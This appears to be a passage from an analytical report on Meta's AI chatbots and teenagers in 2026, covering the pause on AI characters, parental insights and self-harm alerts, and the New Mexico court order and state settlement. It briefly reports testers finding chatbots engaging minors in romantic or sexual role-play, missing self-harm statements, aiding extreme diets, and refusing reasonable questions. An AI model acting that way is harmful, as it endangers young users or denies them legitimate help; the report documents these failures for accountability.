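The same problem arises when teenagers use the assistant as a companion. "Relationships" includes friendships, families, self-identity and "interactions with AI," while "Writing" includes romantic writing. A teenager who asks the assistant to play an older brother every night might appear under "Relationships," and so might one who once asked how to cheer up a friend. Meta's description doesn't mention a count of messages or hours, though even a rough count would help parents tell these cases apart.

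The list of apps in Meta's April post omits WhatsApp, although teenagers can use the assistant there. Because the insights cover each app separately, a parent could see a reassuring list for Instagram while most of their teenager's conversations took place on WhatsApp.

### Alerts about suicide and self-harm in July 2026

On February 26, 2026, Instagram announced that it would alert supervising parents when their children repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm, Fortune (2026) reported. Instagram already blocked results for these searches by teenagers and directed them to helplines. Meta was also working on alerts for conversations with its AI, and released them on July 16.

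A search alert requires several searches within a short time, whereas a single conversation can trigger a chat alert. Meta built a separate AI system to find chats in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person reviews every flagged chat before Meta contacts the parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta sends the alert anyway and accepts that some parents will be alarmed unnecessarily.

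The parent learns that the teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm and receives expert advice on how to talk about it. In its announcement, Meta did not say that parents would receive the conversation itself. It also did not say how quickly the reviewer must act, though a day's delay could make the alert useless.

Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but they cannot find chats that the AI system missed, because they see only what it flags. This is a serious limitation for Meta AI in particular, since it had missed plain statements about self-harm in Common Sense Media's tests. The new dedicated system should do better, but Meta has not published the share of chats about self-harm that it catches.

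At launch, the alerts went to parents using Instagram supervision in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and were due to reach the rest of the world by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). By October 29, self-harm alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to ABC15's *Interactive* (2026).

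The alerts do not cover eating disorders, although Meta had named these among the subjects its chatbots handled badly in August 2025. A girl's request for an extreme diet would presumably appear under "Health and Well-being" or "Lifestyle," which includes food and drink.

Meta also had more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teenagers' mental health review the assistant's answers to hundreds of prompts. It is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and not end the conversation abruptly. This appears to conflict with Meta's help page, which states that the assistant "will not engage on sensitive topics with teens such as suicide." The July approach is better for a teenager in distress, who could easily take a flat refusal as another rejection. But a longer conversation also gives the model more chances to write something harmful, so the clinicians' scores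 would be worth publishing.

In July, Meta also announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services if a chat suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. Unlike the alerts, the new system would not require a parent to set anything up.

### Limited Content and the Meta AI app

Also in July, Meta extended a stricter setting called Limited Content to conversations with its AI. It had announced the setting for Instagram the previous October. Teenagers are in the 13+ setting by default, and a parent can move them to Limited Content, in which the assistant declines "a broader range of prompts." Meta did not list the additional subjects, so parents cannot tell in advance what they are blocking. The assistant was already refusing some reasonable questions in Common Sense Media's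 tests, and a stricter filter could block more of them.

On October 5, 2026, Meta added parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents who turn it on can see seven days of their teen's chat topics, but not the conversations, and can choose the Limited Content setting for the app, Hutchinson reported. They can change the setting in the app or in Family Center, Meta's site for parents.

MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) confirms that the October release was worldwide. According to CoRRiENTE, it brought the topic insights to Japan for the first time, including those in Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. In April, Meta had promised the insights to parents everywhere "in the coming weeks." Japanese parents got them more than five months later, and still did not have alerts about AI chats in October.

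### Whether the characters have returned

By early December 2026, more than ten months into the "temporary" pause, Meta had not announced a new version of its AI characters for teenagers or adults.

The clearest sign that Meta intends otherwise came on August 10, when it stopped people from making new characters or editing old ones. It said it wanted to focus on products powered by Muse Spark, a newer AI model. Adults can still chat with existing characters, which Meta is moving to its latest models. That could improve the replies, but Meta did not present the change as the new version it had promised in January. In *Explaining AI Studio*, Rijo (2026) described the product in October as "winding down."

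Meta's attention has moved to Muse, an agent it launched in September for tasks such as planning a trip or booking tickets. Users name Muse and can message it on WhatsApp as they would a person (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*). This makes it somewhat like a character, though Meta is selling it as help with errands. The company may still plan a separate set of characters for teenagers, but the version they are waiting for may never appear.

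The table compares Meta's promises with what it had delivered by early December 2026.

| Promise | When Meta made it | What Meta had delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to turn off all character chats | October 2025, for early 2026 | Not released; the pause closes the characters to every teenager Meta identifies |
| Blocking of single characters | October 2025, for early 2026 | Not released |
| Topic insights for the assistant | October 2025, for early 2026 | April 2026 in five countries; worldwide, with the Meta AI app added, in October |
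| Topic insights for characters | October 2025, for early 2026 | Not released |
| New version of the characters | January 2026, no date | No launch announced |
| Alerts about suicide and self-harm in AI chats | February 2026, no date | July 2026 in four countries; the rest due by the end of the year |
| Contact with emergency services over AI chats | July 2026, no date | No launch announced |

### How many families use supervision

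Topic insights and alerts reach only parents who have set up supervision, so their value depends heavily on how many have. In April 2026, Meta wrote that the number of American teenagers in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year, but it gave no starting figure. The share of teenagers could have risen from 2% to 5%, for example, or from 20% to 45%.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that parents supervise 20% of teenagers, that the alert system catches 80% of those who tell the assistant they are at risk, and that supervised teenagers are at risk as often as others. Parents would then hear about 16% of the teenagers in danger:

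share of cases that reach a parent = share supervised × share detected = 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16

A perfect detector would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the number of supervised teenagers would raise it to 32%. Getting more parents to use supervision could therefore help more than improving the detector.

The real result may be worse than the formula suggests. Parents who set up supervision are probably more attentive than average, so their children may need the alerts least. Teenagers may also be talking to the assistant without parental supervision, through a second account or one with an adult's birthday that Meta has not questioned.

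Meta concedes in its guide for parents that they sometimes find existing controls "confusing or limited." Under the August settlement, Meta must encourage parents to set up supervision and send them periodic updates, including on any protective settings their teenager tries to change. An outside auditor will check compliance each year for five years. Meta could easily publish the share of Teen Accounts with a supervising parent and the share of those parents who have opened the Insights tab in the past month.

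### Privacy and the burden on parents

Even a broad topic can reveal something a teenager wants to keep private. One of Meta's 16 headings is "Spirituality", which covers traditional and alternative faiths. A 16-year-old with doubts in a strict religious family might have good reason to keep that heading from their parents. Another teenager might stop confiding in the assistant about self-harm after learning that it could lead to a message to a parent, and turn to a chatbot that sends none. That would be a poor outcome if the assistant had been directing the teenager to a helpline, though the parent's help may often be worth the risk.

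Larry Magid, who runs the online safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if a child may be in danger. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) makes the same argument. Magid is not a detached judge, since he said in Meta's announcement that he had pressed the company to adopt the alerts, and Meta offers ConnectSafely's guide on its own site. His distinction is still sensible, because the case for telling a parent about a suicidal child is much stronger than the case for a weekly list of everything the child was curious about.

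Meta tries to make showing parents their teenager's chat topics less intrusive by hiding the messages and encouraging parents to look at the topics together with their teenager. It suggests that parents bring up a topic and ask what has been on the teenager's mind. But this advice does not address the loss of privacy from chat alerts, where a stranger working for Meta reads the flagged conversation, which may be one of the most private the teenager has ever had.

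Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against the commercial exploitation of children, has a different complaint. It argues that the insights make parents, rather than the platform, responsible for safety, Android Central reported. A parent has to set up supervision, open the tab, work out what a label such as "Relationships" refers to that week and start an awkward conversation.

In its April post, Meta described the insights as a complement to the protections built into Teen Accounts. The 13+ setting applies by default, and the assistant is supposed to direct a teenager in crisis to a helpline whether or not a parent is watching. This is a partly fair answer, because parents don't have to set the rule against romantic chats themselves. But it depends on the default protections working, and outsiders have little recent evidence that they do.

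Fairplay's objection would be stronger if the characters returned on the terms of the October plan, because they would be available to every teenager whose parents had not switched them off, including all those whose accounts have no parental supervision. Meta could instead keep the characters off until a parent switched them on, but it has not announced which default it would use.

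## The New Mexico case and what the court ordered on chatbots

On August 6, 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualized chats between its chatbots and anyone under 18. The case had started nearly three years earlier with a different complaint, about adults who used Facebook and Instagram to find children.

### A suit about predators and safety claims

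Torrez, the state's attorney general, sued Meta on December 5, 2023, ten weeks after the company launched its first AI characters. His investigators had set up decoy accounts for invented children aged 14 and younger. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, Meta's platforms showed these accounts sexually explicit images and posts even when the "children" had expressed no interest. The investigators also invented a mother who offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking, and the state alleged that Meta failed to detect and disable her Facebook account.

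In the complaint, Torrez called Facebook and Instagram "a marketplace for predators," as KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation* reports. He made two kinds of claim, neither of which depended on chatbots. Under the state's Unfair Practices Act, he argued that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were. He also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct harmed public health or safety.

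Meta denied the allegations and tried several times to have the case dismissed. One of its defences was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court rejected that defence in May 2024 (Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026). On January 12, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid denied all of Meta's motions for summary judgment, which could have decided claims without a trial (New Mexico Political Report, *New Mexico AG's lawsuit against Meta heads to trial*, 2026).

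Chatbots came into the case through evidence that did not exist when Torrez sued. Meta kept developing them while the lawyers exchanged documents, so by the time of the trial the state had staff messages from early 2024 and a red-teaming report from June 2025. This evidence fit the consumer-protection claim fairly well, because the state was accusing Meta of making public claims about safety that contradicted what its own staff knew.

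### Meta's request to keep chatbots out of the trial

In January 2026, Meta asked Biedscheid to bar several subjects from the jury trial, including chatbots, self-harm, statewide harms, Meta's wealth and the app for rating looks that Zuckerberg had made in college. Lawyers often make such requests, called motions in limine, to stop jurors from hearing evidence that is irrelevant or likely to prejudice them. Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026) reported the requests on January 21, two days before Meta announced the pause.

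Mark Lemley, the Stanford law professor who had also commented on Meta's celebrity characters, thought the requests about wealth and the college app were standard. He called the ones about self-harm, statewide harms and chatbots "quite aggressive," but said it was hard for someone outside the case to know whether Meta had a specific reason for them. Lemley had defended Meta in a copyright case but dropped it as a client over what he called its "descent into toxic masculinity and neo-Nazi madness."

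Meta had a reasonable argument. The jury had to decide whether the company had misled people about its platforms, and transcripts of a chatbot flirting with a supposed 13-year-old could easily have turned jurors against Meta on everything else. But jurors can't judge whether a company hid its products' risks without hearing what those risks were.

Biedscheid's judgment does not record how he ruled on the chatbot request. He cannot have granted it in full, because McCoy testified about Meta's chatbots before the jury in February and Levine testified about them before the judge in May. Meta had more success with its request about statewide harms, one of those that Lemley found aggressive. Biedscheid largely kept evidence about the statewide nuisance out of the first trial to avoid confusing the jurors, and reserved it for the second.

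### The jury trial and the $375 million penalty

The jury trial ran from February 2 to March 24, 2026, and dealt only with the Unfair Practices Act. Donald Migliori, a lawyer for the state, said in his opening statement that Meta clearly knew internally that "youth safety is not its corporate priority," Bloomberg Government reported. After nearly seven weeks of evidence, the jurors took less than a day to find Meta liable.

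They had to turn that finding into a number of violations. Biedscheid told them to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jury arrived at 75,000 and set the highest penalty the law allows for each:

75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375,000,000

Meta's internal data showed 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. The jury's count equals about 38% of that number, though the comparison is rough because the jury was not counting Instagram users in a single month.

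JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* describes findings about sexual exploitation and false statements on children's safety. The jury gave one total for all the risks it heard about, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot evidence changed the result. The verdict is therefore not a finding that chatbots harmed 75,000 children.

In April, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico, according to Gioino (2026) in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Biedscheid had not yet ordered any changes to the apps.

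### The bench trial and the August judgment

Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury from May 4 to May 22. He had to decide whether a public nuisance existed and, if so, what abatement it required, meaning the payments and changes of conduct meant to end it and repair its effects. The state's many requests included a ban on infinite scroll and autoplay. Before opening statements, he warned that he was not "the easiest sell" on becoming "a one-person legislature," News From The States reported.

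On May 14 the judge refused Meta's request to end the case midway. Meta then called an executive to testify and began arguing that the changes the state sought were unnecessary or even counterproductive (Salvatore 2026, *Meta Starts NM Defense As Midtrial Win Bid Fails*).

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to the owner of a polluting factory. They argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and clean up, but may not close the factory or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to find against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. He held that other companies' contributions to the harm did not excuse Meta.

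Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid thought their approach left out too much of the evidence. This testimony was about social media, and none of it measured the effect of talking to a chatbot.

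Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for repairing the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. He cut the state expert's proposed 15-year plan to five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared the blame. Education Week (2026) called the $567 million a fine, but the fine was the jury's separate $375 million penalty, which brings the total to $942 million.

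Meta's duties also last five years and include limiting each user under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, about three hours a day, and turning off most notifications to them at night and during school hours. Biedscheid did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms. He reasoned that restricting features used across the industry would put Meta at a disadvantage to its competitors and might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

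### The reasoning in paragraphs 157 to 159

Four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs are about chatbots. One is the sentence about Levine's testimony, which takes up about eight pages of the trial transcript. The other three, paragraphs 157 to 159, contain the reasoning and the order.

Biedscheid dismissed Meta's surprise that people misused its chatbots. He concluded that malicious or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected," and that Meta therefore had to prevent the harmful chats.

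The second half of that phrase matters legally. Earlier in the judgment, Biedscheid explained that a New Mexico court may restrain conduct to prevent a future nuisance if the harm is "highly probable," but not if it is merely uncertain. Foreseeability alone would not meet that standard, because many foreseeable things are unlikely. Reasonable expectation comes closer.

Some teenagers will predictably try to start a sexual chat, but it is harder to show that these chats harm enough people to count as a public nuisance, or as part of one. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court made no finding about how many teenagers in the state had had such a chat, and did not identify anyone injured by one. Biedscheid treated the chatbots as an extension of the harmful contacts between adults and children that he had found on the platforms, for which he had far more evidence.

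The judge was also lenient with Meta in writing only about misuse. Before August 2025, Meta's written standards permitted its chatbots to give a 14-year-old a romantic reply, even when no one was misusing the chatbot. Those standards would have been a firmer basis for the order, but the judgment does not mention them.

Biedscheid does not discuss Section 230 or free speech in the chatbot paragraphs either, although these were his reasons for leaving several other features alone. Section 230 is probably a weaker defence here because Meta's software writes the replies. User-made characters complicate this because a member of the public supplied the persona. The free-speech question is harder because he banned conversations based on their subject.

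### What Meta has to prevent

Paragraph 159 requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualized or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

The first part mostly turns Meta's current policy into a legal duty. Meta already tells its chatbots to avoid romance with teenagers, but it can change that policy at will, as it did in 2025. For the next five years, doing so in New Mexico would violate a court order.

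Biedscheid did not define "romantic." His word "interactions" helps a little, because it refers to what happens between the teenager and the chatbot. A teenager who asks for advice about a crush is discussing romance without interacting romantically with the chatbot. A 16-year-old who rehearses *Romeo and Juliet* with the chatbot reading Romeo is harder to classify.

The part about adults covers the characters that Sinha had objected to in January 2024 and that The Wall Street Journal found a year later. It would also cover an adult who pretends to be 15 while a character plays the grown-up. But the word "discusses" is so broad that, read literally, this part would stop a woman from telling the assistant about abuse she suffered as a girl, or a father from asking what to do about a stranger's messages to his son. Biedscheid almost certainly didn't intend that, but if Meta responds with a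 crude filter, it will turn these people away.

"Prevent" is a demanding word for a product whose replies vary from one chat to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that teenagers in New Mexico have a million chats a year with Meta's chatbots, and that one chat in 100,000 turns romantic despite every safeguard. If *f* is that failure rate, *n* is the number of chats and the failures are independent, then:

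chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With about ten failures expected, the chance of at least one is more than 99.99%. Even with very good software, Meta would break the order every year if a single bad chat counted as a breach. Elsewhere in the judgment, Biedscheid set targets that Meta can meet, such as having a person review certain reports within 48 hours. He didn't specify how many chatbot failures are allowed, so he may have to decide that later.

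The order also makes no exception for teenagers whom Meta takes for adults. Biedscheid limited the notification restrictions to "known or estimated" accounts of users under 18, but paragraph 159 does not include those words. Meta could argue that the section on age assurance supplies that limit, since nobody can apply a rule for minors to a user they reasonably believe is 30.

### How the order differs from the pause

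The order and the pause overlap less than their common subject suggests.

| | January 2026 pause | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Worldwide | New Mexico accounts only |
| What it closes to teenagers | All AI characters | Romantic or sexualized chats with a Meta chatbot |
| Meta AI assistant | Left open | Covered by the same ban |
| WhatsApp | Apparently included, since Meta wrote "across our apps" | Excluded |
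| Adults | Free to use the characters | No romantic or sexualized chats involving a minor |
| Length | Until Meta releases a new version | Five years |

The order's main advantage is that it also covers the assistant, given how the assistant behaved in the Journal's tests. Teenagers in New Mexico now have legal protection against sexual role-play by a chatbot, whether or not it has a persona.

The exclusion of WhatsApp makes less sense for chatbots than for the rest of the case. In paragraph 148, Biedscheid found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance because it does not recommend predators or harmful content to teenagers. That is a good reason to treat WhatsApp differently when the danger is a stranger, but its assistant writes its own replies, and a teenager can open a chat with it without any recommendation. The court's order apparently would not prohibit the assistant from playing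 a romantic scene with a 15-year-old in Albuquerque, although Meta's own rules would.

It is unclear whether the abatement orders cover the separate Meta AI app. Biedscheid wrote that they apply to Facebook and Instagram, but the state could argue that paragraph 159 covers "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots" without naming any app. It is also unclear whether the orders cover Messenger, which he listed among Meta's services but not among the three platforms relevant to the case.

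Neither measure deals with the other failures that testers found. The assistant could help a girl plan an extreme diet, or miss her statement that she was cutting herself, without violating paragraph 159. The omission is odd in a judgment largely about depression, eating disorders and suicide. One explanation is that the court's only finding about chatbots concerned sexualized use.

### Whether the characters could return

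Paragraph 159 does not forbid AI characters as such. Meta could bring back a basketball pundit or a study coach for teenagers in New Mexico, as long as the character did not flirt. The limited group of characters that Meta described in October 2025 already excluded romance, so it would comply if the safeguards worked. A character that acts as a devoted best friend would also be allowed, even if a teenager came to depend on it.

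The state has one argument for keeping the characters closed to teenagers, because closing them is certainly a protection and Meta announced the pause during the litigation. Biedscheid noted in paragraph 145 that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents in that period. He ordered Meta not to discontinue or weaken the "minimum standards of protection" before the five years end unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it.

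I doubt this would succeed. Paragraph 145 is in the part of the judgment about sexual exploitation, and its minimum standards seem to be the Teen Account settings listed just before it, such as private accounts and limits on messages from adults. The judgment covers chatbots in a separate section. Meta had also called the pause temporary from the start. Still, the wording is loose enough that a careful company would ask before reopening the characters in New Mexico.

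If the AI characters return, time spent with them on Instagram or Facebook should count towards the 90-hour monthly limit, because Biedscheid made no exception for messaging. The limit might restrain a heavy user more than the ban on romance would.

### Enforcement and a possible appeal

The state had asked for a child safety monitor to oversee Meta's compliance. Biedscheid refused, calling the proposed standards vague, though he may appoint one later if a particular requirement keeps causing disputes. For now, New Mexico has to find violations itself and bring them to court. Its investigators could again use accounts registered to invented teenagers, the method that started the case.

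Meta must also report on each of its duties in court filings every June 30 and December 31. The order does not require Meta to give the number of chatbot conversations tested or the share that turned romantic, both of which a useful report would include. Education Week pointed out that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new measures and that it is unclear how well they will work.

Meta said throughout the case that it had a long record of protecting young people. Before the trial, a spokesperson cited Teen Accounts and the company's tools for parents, and told reporters that Meta was "always working to do better," KANW reported.

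It is unclear whether Meta has appealed. If it does appeal and posts a supersedeas bond, which secures a judgment while a higher court reviews it, the five-year period pauses until the appeal is over, so Meta's duties would end later. Such a bond can also suspend enforcement during the appeal, but the only effect Biedscheid mentions in the order is the pause.

Meta would have serious arguments on appeal. Biedscheid acknowledged that he had found no New Mexico case in which a trial court created an abatement fund, and he relied on decisions from elsewhere, including a California lead paint case. He also found no binding authority that closely matched the Section 230 question. The ban on romantic chats depends on the same nuisance finding as the fund, so if a higher court overturned that finding, the ban would probably be overturned too, even if Meta had no objection to it.

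### The Los Angeles trial and the settlement with other states

While the Santa Fe jury was hearing evidence, the trial at which Zuckerberg testified about age limits was under way in Los Angeles. JURIST described it as the first case on whether technology companies are liable for children's addiction to social media. By March 25, the day after the New Mexico verdict, Tech Policy Press, which Hendrix edits, had published an analysis of "landmark verdicts" over social media harms. The plural suggests that the Los Angeles jury had also found against the industry. The case was about compulsive use, so even a clear win there would not have set rules for chatbots.

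A third case, in federal court in Oakland, affected far more teenagers. Thirty-three states brought it in 2023, and 29 of them went to trial on August 18, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. Eight days later, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a binding judgment the same day. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

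*Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) called the agreement, worth up to $17.1 billion, the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (EPIC, 2026) gives a figure of about $18 billion, which seems to include a separate agreement with Texas. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) does not list Florida, New Mexico or Texas as participants.

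California's summary of the terms covers time limits, notifications, like counts, cosmetic-surgery filters and age checks. If other platforms accept similar rules, the default daily limit would fall from two hours to one, and the overnight block would grow from six hours to nine. The summary lists no term on AI chatbots. Torrez, who had hoped a national agreement would match what his state had won, told Gioino that the agreement lacked New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors."

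One general term might still affect chatbots. Meta may not make false or misleading statements about its safety features, which could include claims about how its AI treats teenagers. If Meta told parents in Ohio that its assistant never flirts with minors, and tests showed that it did, the state might have a case over the false claim. But the state could not use the settlement to challenge the flirting itself unless another term covered it.

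The omission is less surprising given the lawsuit's age. The states sued in 2023, when Meta's characters had barely appeared, over compulsive use, misleading statements and the data of children under 13. New Mexico's suit was just as old, but it went through two trials in which witnesses discussed chatbots, and a judge could respond to their testimony.

Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, EPIC notes, so other courts may still take up the question. Gioino reported that, days before the Oakland trial began, Torrez was already drafting a state bill to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots.

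## Why Meta acted when it did and how the pause was received

Meta announced the pause on a Friday. The following Monday, a court filing by New Mexico made Meta employees' messages about the chatbots public, and the state's case went to trial a week later. Several journalists linked the pause to litigation, but Meta gave a reason related to product development.

### Meta's explanation

Sophie Vogel, a Meta spokesperson, gave the fullest explanation for the pause to The Verge on the day it was announced. *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* (Peters, 2026) quotes her as saying that since October, Meta had begun work on "a new iteration of AI characters" for adults and teenagers. Meta did not want to build the parental controls twice, so it closed the current characters to teenagers while it worked on the new ones, which would have controls when teenagers got them.

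Meta's explanation is sensible, because a tool for blocking individual characters has to fit the way the app lists them, and a team that expects the product to change soon would waste work building the tool for the old version. The explanation is also consistent with what Meta kept available. Adults kept the characters because Meta had not promised controls for them, and the assistant stayed available because it was not due for a new version.

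The pause also helped Meta with a deadline. The company had promised the controls for early 2026, and a rebuild was likely to delay them. The pause meant that teenagers would at least not be using the characters without those controls.

Accounts of the new version differed. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, a Bloomberg brief based on TechCrunch's reporting, wrote that Meta wanted to develop a special version for teenagers. That would suggest Meta thought the existing characters were unsuitable for them, whereas a general upgrade would not. Vogel's statement is more specific and comes directly from the company, so it is better evidence of what Meta said it was doing.

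Vogel explained why Meta did not build controls for the old characters, but not why it paused teenagers' access before the new ones were ready. Companies often keep an old version running until its replacement arrives. In October, Mosseri and Wang had described the characters open to teenagers as limited to age-appropriate topics. If Meta still believed that, it could have kept those characters available for a few more months.

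The simplest control Meta had promised parents was an off switch for the AI characters. The pause required Meta to block particular accounts from using the characters, which is much of what such a switch does, so Meta could probably have given parents that one control without much duplicated work.

Meta also told TechCrunch, in an explanation Peters repeats, that it acted because parents had said they wanted more insight into their teenagers' chats with characters and more control over them. That is a good reason to build parental controls but a weaker one for a pause, which gave parents no say.

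### January 12 to February 9, 2026

- **Monday, January 12:** Judge Biedscheid denies Meta's motions for summary judgment, which clears the way for the New Mexico trial.
- **Friday, January 16:** Meta defends its record on teenagers in Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a reply to "a number of lawsuits."
- **Wednesday, January 21:** Wired reports that Meta has asked Biedscheid to keep chatbots, among other subjects, out of the jury trial.
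- **Friday, January 23:** Meta announces the pause at 9 a.m. Pacific time.
- **Monday, January 26:** The employees' messages about romance and parental controls become public.
- **Tuesday, January 27:** Reuters reports on the messages.
- **Monday, February 2:** The jury trial begins in Santa Fe.
- **Friday, February 6:** Senators Katie Britt and Brian Schatz release a letter asking Zuckerberg why Meta delayed protections for young users.
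- **Monday, February 9:** Lawyers make their opening statements in Santa Fe. On the same day, Bloomberg Government reported, Meta and Google face the start of the Los Angeles trial.

Meta's January 16 post is the most useful of these for judging when it decided on the pause. In it, Meta mentioned its planned AI controls but not a pause, and wrote that parents "should have the final say over how they engage with technology." A week later, it closed the characters to all teenagers, regardless of their parents' wishes. Meta may have decided during that week, which would suggest haste, or it may have decided earlier and kept the news for a separate announcement.

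### What the trials can explain

The trials are the most obvious rival explanation, and New Mexico's fits better than the one in Los Angeles because it was about the sexual exploitation of children and the state wanted to use evidence about chatbots. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reported that, before the trial, the state complained that Meta had not fully handed over its records on chatbots that reportedly had sexualized conversations with minors. The state also said Meta would not consent to a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher who claimed that company lawyers had interfered with research on young users' safety. Meta replied that the material was irrelevant and fell outside an earlier court order.

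The Los Angeles plaintiffs argued that the companies' platforms had addicted a teenage girl and caused her depression and anxiety. Meta's 2026 pause could not undo any harm she had already suffered.

The pause could not change the past conduct at issue in Santa Fe, where the jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people and count the users already affected. It also did not strengthen the defence that Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff presented in his opening statement. He argued that the company had repeatedly warned that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he told the jury.

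Meta had more to gain in the second phase of the case, in which the judge would decide what it had to change. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court later explained that damages apply to past conduct, while an injunction "applies only to the future." It therefore considered remedies only for harm that was ongoing or highly probable. If teenagers could no longer reach the characters, Meta could argue that there was less to prohibit. The pause would also prevent new incidents that lawyers could use in other cases and give Meta's witnesses a better answer if they were asked on the stand about chatbots.

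The pause did not prevent a court order on Meta's chatbots, if that was its aim. In August, the court banned romantic and sexualized chats with minors, writing in the present tense that harmful engagement "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way." The pause had given Meta only a weak argument against an order, since teenagers could still use the assistant and the company had called the pause temporary.

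Meta was trying to keep chatbots out of the trial, but the announcement produced a day of headlines about chatbots and children, some of which mentioned the trial. A company concerned only with the jury might have kept quiet, or it might have decided that a story about closing the characters was better than one about leaving them open. The dates are compatible with either possibility.

### The messages, the regulators and the competitors

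The three-day gap between the pause and the release of the employees' messages shows only the order of events. To show that the coming release prompted the pause, one would need to know when Meta learned the release date and when it decided on the pause. Meta knew what was in the messages because it had handed them over to the state. One reported that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, so a stricter measure just before the release would have been convenient for Meta. But Meta could already respond by pointing to the parental controls it had announced in October.

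Officials had begun pressing Meta months before the pause. In August 2025, after Reuters published Meta's chatbot standards, a group of senators wrote to Zuckerberg. According to Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, they urged Meta to bar targeted advertising to minors, set up a mental health referral system and spend more on research into how chatbots affect children's development. Forty-four attorneys general also sent an open letter to chatbot companies, 404 Media reported.

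The demand most similar to the pause came from Markey that September, when he called on Meta to stop minors' access to its chatbots until it could "adequately demonstrate" that they would not put children's privacy and safety at risk. Four months later, Meta met part of this demand by pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters. Political pressure helps explain why Meta was restricting its chatbots, but that pressure had been building for five months and does not explain why Meta chose January 23.

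Character.AI, a service built around chatbot personas, had already announced a ban on minors in October 2025. Fortune (2025) covered the ban on October 29, 12 days after Meta had presented its parental controls, and mentioned those controls in the same article. Meta's optional controls looked lenient compared with a ban. In January, OpenAI announced new age checks for ChatGPT users, which Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, mentioned alongside the pause. These examples made it easier for Meta to close its characters to teenagers, because it would not be the only company turning them away, but they do not show that Meta was following anyone.

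Meta still had not reopened the characters to teenagers in December, although the hearings had ended in May. This counts against the view that the pause was only a gesture for the trials. It also counts against the view that Meta was only waiting to release a new version, which should have appeared by then unless the company changed its plans.

Vogel's reason was probably true but incomplete. Meta was rebuilding the characters and did not want to spend money on the old ones. The trials, the messages and the political pressure also made it riskier to leave the old ones open to teenagers in the meantime. Only Meta's internal records could show how much each factor mattered.

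### How the press reported it

News outlets emphasized different parts of the story. Reuters led with the suspension and the updated characters, then turned to parental controls. Fox Business linked the suspension to safety in its headline, *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*. Engadget noted just below its headline, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, that underage users had reportedly had sexual conversations with the characters.

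MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions* began with the New Mexico trial, which Oreskovic also mentioned. The Associated Press instead reported, in a story The Republic ran as *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*, that the pause came a week before Meta, TikTok and YouTube were due to stand trial in Los Angeles. That trial opened 17 days after the announcement, perhaps because the court had to choose a jury first.

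YPulse's *Meta is suspending teens access to AI characters* (2026) made the strongest claim about the timing, saying it "isn't coincidental." Its only evidence was the approaching trial, and it described the New Mexico case as one about social media addiction, which was the subject of the Los Angeles case.

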